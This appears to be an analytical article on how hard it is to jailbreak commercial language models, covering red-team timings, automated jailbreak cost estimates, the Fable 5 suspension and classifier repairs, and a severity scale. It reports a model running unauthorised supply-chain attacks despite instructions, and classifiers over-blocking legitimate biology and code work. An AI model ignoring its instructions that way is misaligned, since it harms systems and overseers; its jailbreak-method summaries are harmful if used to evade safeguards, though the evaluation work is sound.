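Real tries are not independent, partly because some requests are much harder to unlock than others. Suppose 1% of harmful requests have a 10% chance of success per try and the rest have none. The average chance per try is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 tries on each request an attacker would have answers to about 1% of them instead of 63%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines earlier jailbreak experiments in which average success approached 100% along a power law, more slowly than the formula predicts for a single fixed p. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law. Either way, the results of a few hundred tries are an unreliable guide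 to the result of a million.

Attempts that use the same technique also tend to fail for the same reason. Someone who tried one role-play jailbreak after another on Claude v1.3 would have learned little from each refusal, while a different technique could have worked immediately. Repeating one technique is therefore less useful than the formula suggests, and trying different ones is more useful.

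Attackers can learn from refusals too, but the gains may run out quickly. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one automated attack revised its requests step by step. It succeeded 477 times against Fable 5, including 247 times at the first step, and new successes had become much rarer by the third. The counts don't measure how dangerous the answers were. Providers can also stop such an attack early by suspending an account that keeps triggering their checks.

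Repeated tries also give the judge, which decides whether each answer is harmful, more chances to make mistakes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment that repeated unchanged harmful requests many times. The success rate was 100% when a program counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, but 50% when an AI model judged the answers more strictly. An informal manual review found a rate of 42%. Some of the apparent successes may have been incoherent text. Even at the lower rates, one refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse the same request next time.

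### Ambiguous requests and false alarms

Even a perfect reader could not judge some requests, because the text does not contain the necessary information. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A tester and a criminal may type the same request. Anthropic classes penetration testing as high-risk dual use, where work is legitimate or harmful depending on who does it and with what authorisation. It intends to block the whole category on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users.

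In biology, too, legitimate research can involve dangerous materials. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic also warns that sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. It therefore blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, including many from students and patients.

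Anthropic responds to this uncertainty with a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. This lets the classifier block a harmful request even if it looks somewhat safer than it is. A jailbreak that slightly shifts the classifier's judgement will unlock only requests in the margin, whose answers are probably harmless. But no margin short of blocking everything will stop a jailbreak that makes a harmful request look plainly innocent.

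Harmless users pay for the margin, and because they vastly outnumber attackers, even a small error rate affects many of them. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 |

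Fewer than 1 in 100 of the blocked requests are harmful, even though the classifier correctly identifies 99% of harmful requests and 99% of harmless ones. The rarer harmful requests are, the larger the share of blocks that are false alarms, which statisticians call a base-rate effect. A provider that suspended every user after one block would mostly punish innocent people.

Suppose the provider widens the margin until the classifier catches all 100 harmful requests but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It now blocks 49,995 harmless requests, 39,996 more than before, to stop one more harmful request. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. It might be worthwhile if the request is for help with a pandemic pathogen, but probably isn't if the request is for help with a minor software flaw that other models can also find.

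A second, more careful check of the blocked requests could reduce the false alarms at modest expense. If it upheld 1% of those false alarms, about 100 of the original 9,999 would remain. But it would not catch the one harmful request that the first classifier let through. Improving the first classifier can reduce both kinds of error, as Anthropic tried to do when it retrained its biology classifier in August.

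### Cost as a more realistic aim

Providers can reply that any guardrail can be broken, but that it still works if breaking it takes too much effort. Anthropic, for example, claims that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce". The theorems do not contradict that claim. They show that jailbreaks exist under certain assumptions, but do not measure how hard it is to find one in a real system.

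Tests can be misleading, however, if the testers only replay known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations of most had found success rates near zero. Of the tests Anthropic described at Fable 5's launch, the one with 30 publicly known techniques resembles a replay. The bug bounty is better evidence of how much effort a jailbreak takes, since its participants could change their approach after each failure.

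The results from Nasr and colleagues do not refute the cost argument either. They gave their attackers large computing resources to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They also tested the defences one at a time, whereas a deployed system combines several. But they draw a useful comparison with cryptography, where breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone can perform. A defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day falls far short of that standard.

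The difficulty of finding a jailbreak offers less protection once the jailbreak becomes public. If a specialist spends 200 hours finding a technique and 1,000 people then use it, that averages 12 minutes of searching per user. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks accounts for this by scoring how easily an attacker can obtain a technique separately from how much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Making jailbreaks hard to find therefore helps most when the provider learns of a technique and fixes the gap before the technique spreads.

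Whether a guardrail deters attackers also depends on their resources. If finding a jailbreak took a week of expert work, most people who are just curious would give up, but a state weapons programme would not. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical programmes. Stopping them would require making jailbreaks far harder to find, or noticing the attackers while they search.

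Providers also cannot assume that stronger models force attackers to work harder. In the red-team study of Fable 5, the most effective attack on its successor, Fable 5.1, also took the least effort of those tested and used no refinement steps. This result is evidence against the claim that attackers must work harder only to the extent that the answers were dangerous. If the answers fell within the safety margin, an attacker gained little by obtaining them easily.

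Making jailbreaks harder to find is therefore a sound aim, but claims of success need measurements for each served system and each kind of harm. One such measurement is the bug bounty's 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak. It suggests that the search was hard for the participants, but doesn't show how much effort a better-funded team would need, or someone who tries a technique the participants did not think of.

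## How quickly and cheaply are jailbreaks found in released models?

The bug bounty on Fable 5 measured effort in hours of human searching. Researchers who automate the search can also measure its cost, because they pay for every request to a model. Some models look strong on one measure and weak on the other, mainly because a person who studies each refusal finds attacks that aren't on a fixed list.

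### Hours of expert work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested leading models since November 2023. In results published in May 2024, it found every model it tested highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. Its later *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes finding a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards AISI had tested. These jailbreaks obtained forbidden information that was about as accurate as a similar model would give without safeguards. Some of them took far longer to find than others.

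AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. It measured how long an expert red teamer, someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses, needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. The first model took 10 minutes because a publicly known technique still worked on it. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new technique.

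That figure comes from two models, with one timing for each. AISI did not name the models, so readers cannot tell whether one company improved its guardrails or a second company had better ones. The 10-minute result also depended on a single known technique. If the provider had blocked that technique, the expert might have needed hours, and the ratio would have shrunk without any deeper change to the guardrails.

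The time an expert takes to find a jailbreak doesn't account for the expert's experience and sometimes special access. OpenAI says that when AISI tested its biological safeguards, it gave the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its internal monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could probe others separately. An outside attacker would have none of this access, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts did.

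AISI also stopped timing the experts once the model complied at a high rate. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because it does not measure whether an answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

Biological misuse is one of the best-defended subjects, so the seven hours would not apply to most others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at AISI, Davies described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across recent models from different providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric".

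More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. AISI used data from a public competition, run with the security company Gray Swan AI, to compare models' resistance to attack with their scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge. The scores accounted for just under 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of a guardrail depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into building and testing it.

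According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, only one attack fully succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers in more than 3,700 hours of human red teaming. In February 2026, AISI reported that its automated attack had found universal jailbreaks of those classifiers for about $330 and of OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 for about $210. The attack had taken months to develop, and AISI ran it on accounts exempt from bans.

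OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date". AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cybersecurity safeguards, The Decoder reported. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-turn requests in which the model acted as an agent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

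The security vendor Penligent, describing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI also found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbroken model could still carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and it appeared to do about as well as usual on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and mitigated them before release, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

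Safeguards may still be improving, even though GPT-5.5 took six hours to jailbreak and the earlier, unnamed model took seven. The two tests covered different harms, and Davies's example suggests that jailbreaks on subjects outside biology once took minutes. Six hours may therefore be a real improvement for cybersecurity, though it is still less than a working day.

### The price of an automated search

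Few attackers are as skilled as AISI's experts. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, tested what someone could achieve with techniques that are easy to find. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. They tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by one experienced red teamer.

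They ran these attacks through the APIs of four providers in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026. The main comparison covers Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. By the time they tested Fable 5, Anthropic had added the classifier that closed June's narrow bypass.

The test used 360 harmful requests ("attacker goals"), 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Half asked for technical details that have little legitimate use, without stating a harmful purpose. The other half were less technical but openly harmful. The researchers first sent every request ten times without a jailbreak. Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini each answered one request at least once, and Grok answered 15. Almost all later successes therefore depended on the jailbreaks.

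Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested in stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it succeeded on fewer than four. They then tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half. In the final stage, they used all 72 requests in the domain and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 (75%).

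| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert choices | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Against the two weaker models, the expert's combinations worked far more often than random ones. About 6% of random combinations were universal jailbreaks of Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's choices. For Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert had not tailored the combinations to either model. A skilled attacker could therefore expect to pay much less than the prices in the table, which come from random search.

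Biology was the exception, because random search found no universal jailbreak for biological requests in any of the four models. Grok and Gemini also block far more requests in that domain. When the researchers sent biological requests without a jailbreak, Gemini's API rejected at least 97% of them before the model wrote anything, and Grok's rejected more than 80%, but neither rejected any cybersecurity requests. Fable 5's API rejected every request in all five domains. This pattern suggests that blocking requests before they reach the model provides much of the protection, although the test did not isolate its effect.

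Newer versions are not always safer. None of the ten biological jailbreaks that the expert's combinations had produced in Grok 4.3 worked on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in every other domain. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the older Anthropic and OpenAI models in the test, had no universal jailbreaks either. A separate August security ranking by the security company F5 (2026) also put Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last.

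An AI model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each answer complied, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the judge had wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. If it missed the same share throughout the test, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would have scored about 69% and not counted as universal. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low.

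The judge's miss rate for the two stronger models is unknown. None of the 600 sampled answers came from Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The sample included older Anthropic and OpenAI models, but no successful jailbreaks of them. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. They cite recent research that found jailbreaks no longer make capable models noticeably less useful, but this is indirect evidence about the accuracy of these answers.

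### How FAR.AI estimated the costs

Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what they had spent on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks the search found. For Grok, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each imply a total of about $3,700.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and would stop after finding it. The researchers therefore also modelled someone who tries combinations in random order, tests each on eight requests, and continues only with those that succeed on at least four. The attacker then tests these on up to 103 requests in total, enough to be reasonably sure that a jailbreak is universal. The expected cost is:

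price per attempt × average attempts per combination × combinations tried per success × redundancy factor

Suppose each attempt costs $0.02 and 10% of combinations pass the first check. Every combination needs eight attempts, and one in ten needs another 95, so the average is 17.5 attempts per combination. If one combination in 50 is a universal jailbreak that passes both checks, the attacker spends $0.02 × 17.5 × 50 = $17.50. A redundancy factor of 2 would double this to $35.

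The redundancy factor rises when the working combinations share many techniques, because FAR.AI treats ten versions of one idea as a smaller weakness than ten separate ideas. This adjustment is debatable, since someone who picks combinations at random will succeed just as often whether or not the working ones are similar.

Under this cost model, the cost per domain, excluding biology, is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists $24 for Grok in cybersecurity, compared with $206 under the cost model. The $24 appears to be a simple average for that domain. An attacker who skipped the eight-request check would typically pay $925 per domain for Grok and $3,300 for Gemini. The ranking of the AI models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried, so it is more reliable than any single price.

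All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They include API charges but not the time it takes to build such a tool or the trouble of replacing accounts that a provider closes. For most people, they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a jailbreak would cost.

### What finding none can prove

A single success proves that a jailbreak exists, but no number of failures can prove that none does. Failures can only limit how common jailbreaks are likely to be. Suppose a share p of all possible combinations would work on a model. If a tester draws n of them independently and at random, the chance that every one fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is:

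p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For FAR.AI's 1,000 random combinations, the upper bound is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

FAR.AI's techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations, so with an upper bound of 0.3%, as many as 300,000 could still be universal jailbreaks if the sample represented the combinations evenly. The upper bound for any single attack strategy is higher, at about 7%, because Timm and colleagues spread their sample across 23 basic strategies, or about 43 combinations for each.

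FAR.AI's figure of more than $14,000 comes from the same rule. Where the search found no universal jailbreak, FAR.AI calculated the cost as if about three of the 1,000 combinations had worked. The result is a lower limit on the average cost, although the launch post describes it as what an attacker "would likely need to spend". A lucky attacker could pay much less. If 0.3% of combinations worked, someone who tried only 100 would have about a 26% chance of finding one.

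Readers also cannot use the lower limit to rank the models that reached it. FAR.AI gives the same figure of $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, so Fable 5 may be much harder to jailbreak than Grok on biological requests, or only slightly harder.

The rule of three applies only to the kind of attack that the testers sampled. It does not cover the 500 expert choices, which the expert did not pick at random. It also does not cover techniques outside the 67, or attacks that adapt to a model's answers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they cost much more to run, though they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

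OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations, yet AISI's experts had found universal jailbreaks of both within hours. OpenAI's repairs may partly explain the difference, since OpenAI changed the safeguards after AISI's tests and before FAR.AI's attacks. But AISI expected more jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol even after those repairs, and a fixed set of known techniques is poorly suited to finding them.

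### Tests of the newest models

FAR.AI finished its tests before GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon came out. Most of the evidence on jailbreaks for Astra comes from its developer, OpenAI. The company claims in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol".

OpenAI based part of this claim on a fixed set of attack prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Other AI models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on them, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of Astra's training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to resist the attackers used in training.

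A harder test used automated attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help across a fixed number of attempts, and OpenAI reports that it did better than earlier models. OpenAI ran both tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it when deployed. The results are evidence that OpenAI has improved the model's own refusals, but they do not measure how long an expert would need to break the complete system.

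Gray Swan tested how well a version of Astra with safeguards switched on resists indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a substantial improvement, but it doesn't measure how well the safeguards hold when users themselves ask for dangerous help.

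Some widely reported tests of Astra show how much damage it might do if jailbroken, but not how hard it is to jailbreak, because they did not test its guardrails. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed unauthorised attacks on simulated software projects in 29.2% of AISI's runs. OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers were off, and nobody had jailbroken the model. AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra, again without the public version's protections, and it broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

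No outside test of how well Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon resists jailbreaks appears to be public yet. The uneven changes from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 suggest that the results for Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are a poor substitute for such tests.

Social media posts cannot supply the missing evidence. Davies observed that such posts make models look very easy to break, while company papers can make them look very hard to break. Both impressions can be accurate, because a post may show one offensive answer on a lightly guarded subject while the company has tested its safeguards against biological misuse. A posted jailbreak is an unconfirmed claim until a tester or the provider verifies it.

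### Better guardrails that experts still break

Guardrails have improved most clearly against people who reuse known techniques. In 2024, basic jailbreaks worked on every model AISI tested. Two years later, 1,500 combinations of common techniques produced no universal jailbreak in any of the four Anthropic and OpenAI models that FAR.AI tested. AISI and FAR.AI used different methods, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Timm and colleagues attribute the four models' strength to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, and say that methods already in use could prevent the other providers' weaknesses.

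There is much less evidence that any guardrail can withstand specialists for long. AISI's published times for finding jailbreaks are mostly in hours, and Davies said that his team developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. He concluded that the field is "a long way from cracking it". Fable 5 is the closest to an exception, since neither bug bounty participants nor FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak. But AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test before launch, and might have found one with more time.

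Even temporary protection can be useful. AISI argues that strong guardrails on the most capable models delay the point at which dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and others time to prepare. The delay depends on the guardrails of every model with the relevant capability, because an attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can turn to another provider. In July 2026, someone with FAR.AI's software could have found a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 by random search for about $58, but the same search would have failed to get help with a biological weapon from any of the four models.

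## What happens after a jailbreak is reported?

Providers can fix only the gaps they know about, and they often learn about them from outsiders. In the best-documented case, researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass Claude Fable 5's guardrails in June 2026. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, but the US government treated it as a threat to national security, and customers worldwide lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

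### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models for its cloud customers, found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the researchers' report within days of the release.

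At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive, a type of order governments use to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. It got a reply at 9:57 pm, but at 9:59 pm it got an error message recommending Opus 4.8. Deployers whose software called Fable 5 by name therefore had less than five hours between the directive and the cut-off.

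Officials were also worried that month about AI and hacking in general. On 22 June, the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier models would transform cyberattack and defence within months. Satter (2026), in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk*, reported that the statement gave few details and that the US cyber defence agency, citing AI threats, had recently cut the deadline for officials to deal with serious vulnerabilities in their networks to three days.

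On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that their talks had made "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July and to the cloud hosts soon afterwards. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, government intervention had never previously led to the suspension of general access to a model.

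### The dispute over severity

Little of the government's argument is public, so it is hard to assess. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had so far provided only verbal evidence. DeepLearning.AI, whose founder Andrew Ng sits on Amazon's board, says the Amazon researchers obtained information about how to conduct a cyberattack.

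There was still a reasonable case for caution. Anyone who fully defeated Fable 5's guardrails could use the hacking skills of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had reserved for a few trusted organisations. Three days after the release, officials had little basis for judging whether Amazon's technique was limited to simple flaws or could be developed into something worse.

Anthropic replied that the technique gave an attacker nothing new. It described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It later tested whether weaker models could match the results. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, were among those that could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic lists could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

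Anthropic's test is good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report, although Anthropic had a strong interest in the result. It is weaker evidence about the technique. If the code Amazon used contained only simple flaws, Fable 5 could not have found difficult ones, even if the prompts had completely bypassed its guardrails. A more informative test would apply the technique to code with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other models can't. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its post doesn't describe such a test.

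Anthropic's own account also changed slightly. Its 12 June statement mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Its 30 June post also mentioned the exploit code, but still described the bypass as giving access to routine defensive work. A few days later, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block, which includes developing exploits. The one demonstrated exploit therefore seems to be something Anthropic intends to block, even if a much weaker model could have written it.

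The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". This endorsement is significant because CAISI belongs to the department that had issued the directive. However, it comes second-hand, without test results, and it is about the safeguards in general rather than the severity of Amazon's finding.

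### A classifier for one technique

Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved safety classifier that targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, it says, Fable 5 may provide some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The Resilient Cyber newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* claims that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post says only that CAISI tested the new safeguards and thought highly of them. The post doesn't give the number of attempts behind the percentage or say how much the wording varied between them.

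The technique that the new classifier was meant to catch looked much like ordinary work. Programmers constantly ask models to find and fix errors in code, and Anthropic's list of benign uses includes debugging and fixing simple vulnerabilities. A classifier that flags people who use such requests to search for weaknesses will also flag some who just want their program to work. Anthropic acknowledged this drawback but did not publish how many more harmless requests the new classifier flags.

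Within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and had become more restrictive about code. The code complaints fit Anthropic's description of the repair. The biology complaints probably have a different cause, since the new classifier targeted cybersecurity and Anthropic had blocked almost all biology from the start. At launch, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* used the question "What is protein?" to show how strict the filters were.

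Before the repair, the classifiers had already disrupted legitimate technical work. When independent organisations tried to evaluate the model in June, it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench. The Resilient Cyber article's writer was using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks when a classifier switched him to Opus 4.8.

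A low average can hide this sort of concentration. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, reports that some developers object to Anthropic's launch figure, fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, because it means little without knowing which sessions are affected. Suppose that 5,000 of every 100,000 sessions involve security-related code and that classifiers interrupt 60% of them. Those 3,000 sessions would be only 3% of the total, but a team that works on such code all day would lose access to the model in most of its sessions.

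Outsiders can estimate how often guardrails block harmless requests by sending some and counting the blocks. seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* did this with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard academic test for language models, and used Opus 4.8 as a control. Sending the same questions before and after a repair would show how many more harmless questions are blocked in the subjects covered. It would reveal little about the effect on programmers, whose requests look nothing like exam questions.

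### Why variants can survive a repair

Amazon sent Anthropic a report containing a particular way of prompting the model and the answers it produced. A provider can turn such a report into training examples, add its own rewordings, and train a classifier to recognise them. The classifier becomes very reliable on requests that resemble the examples. How reliably it catches other ways of getting the same answers depends on how well it generalises, which the 99% figure doesn't measure.

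Resilient Cyber argues that people can phrase one request in endlessly many ways, such as by analogy, as a hypothetical or in code, while filters consist of a finite set of rules. This slightly overstates the difficulty, because a trained classifier can recognise wordings it has never seen. By contrast, Rich Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that with some methods, a few examples are enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. How much a fix blocks therefore has to be measured case by case.

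Providers have to test a repaired guardrail against the variant it blocks least often, because attackers will look for that variant. Suppose the invented provider Northgate repairs its guardrail and blocks 99% of attempts that use the reported technique. Attackers then try ten rewordings. Nine work no better than the original, but the guardrail blocks the tenth only 60% of the time. The average block rate across all eleven versions is still about 95%, but anyone who finds the tenth rewording succeeds 40% of the time.

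Northgate could look for this weakness by keeping some rewordings out of the classifier's training and testing it on them afterwards. Anthropic reported no such figure for the June repair. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July, after the repair, and found no universal jailbreak, which provides some of the missing evidence. But the method Amazon found unlocked only a few tasks, and a search for universal jailbreaks would miss a variant that did the same. Resilient Cyber also mentions an alleged jailbreak of Fable 5 by "Pliny the Liberator", a well-known jailbreaker, who claimed to have combined disguised characters with fictional stories.

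Providers can stop more variants of a jailbreak by making a classifier block the whole activity, not just one way of requesting it, but this also blocks more harmless requests. If Anthropic had blocked every request to find flaws in code, rewording Amazon's technique would not have helped much, but Fable 5 would have been of little use to people who maintain software.

### Rewriting the biology classifier

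Anthropic had started with broad blocking in biology, where it considered the possible harm much greater. By August it wanted to let more harmless questions through without also letting dangerous ones through. Its staff first spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, the written rules for what to allow and what to block. They described harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research questions.

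The new version went live on 7 August, about two months after launch. It reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People asking about symptoms, lab results or biology homework should notice the largest difference, and doctors and nurses can get more help with clinical work. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

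The 85% drop is in all fallbacks, which include correct blocks as well as false positives. Suppose the old classifier blocked 1,000 biology requests, of which 20 were dangerous, and the new one blocks 150 from the same traffic. If the new one still catches all 20, false positives have fallen from 980 to 130 and no more dangerous requests get through. If it catches only 10, false positives have fallen to 140, but ten dangerous requests have reached the model. Fallbacks drop by 85% in both cases. Anthropic published no rate for missed harmful requests, so outsiders can be fairly confident that the change helped harmless users but can't tell whether it weakened the guardrail.

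Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that better detects subtle differences between harmless and dual-use questions. Its diagram of the change also shows the boundary between blocked and allowed requests moving, which reduces the safety margin. Unlike better detection, a smaller margin gives up some protection against borderline requests. Anthropic did not say how much each change contributed to the improvement.

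Tuning can't help researchers whose requests look the same as an attacker's, so Anthropic has also begun to check who is asking. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals more permissive biology safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

### A scale for severity

The dispute in June was partly about what counts as a serious jailbreak, and the two sides had no agreed standard to apply. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it published in early July, covers only cybersecurity and has four criteria:

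- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
- Breadth of capability gain: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization: how little skill and effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

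Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak might produce output that impresses professional hackers but require an expert prompter to use. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain score because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the answers that work.

A reviewer adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix is possible, or if attackers could combine the technique with other open findings.

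*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a demonstration of a common database attack that anyone could find in a tutorial rates CJS-0.

A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0, whatever the other scores would have been. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal. A model that finds it today gives them no new capability, because every security scanner already detects it, so the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

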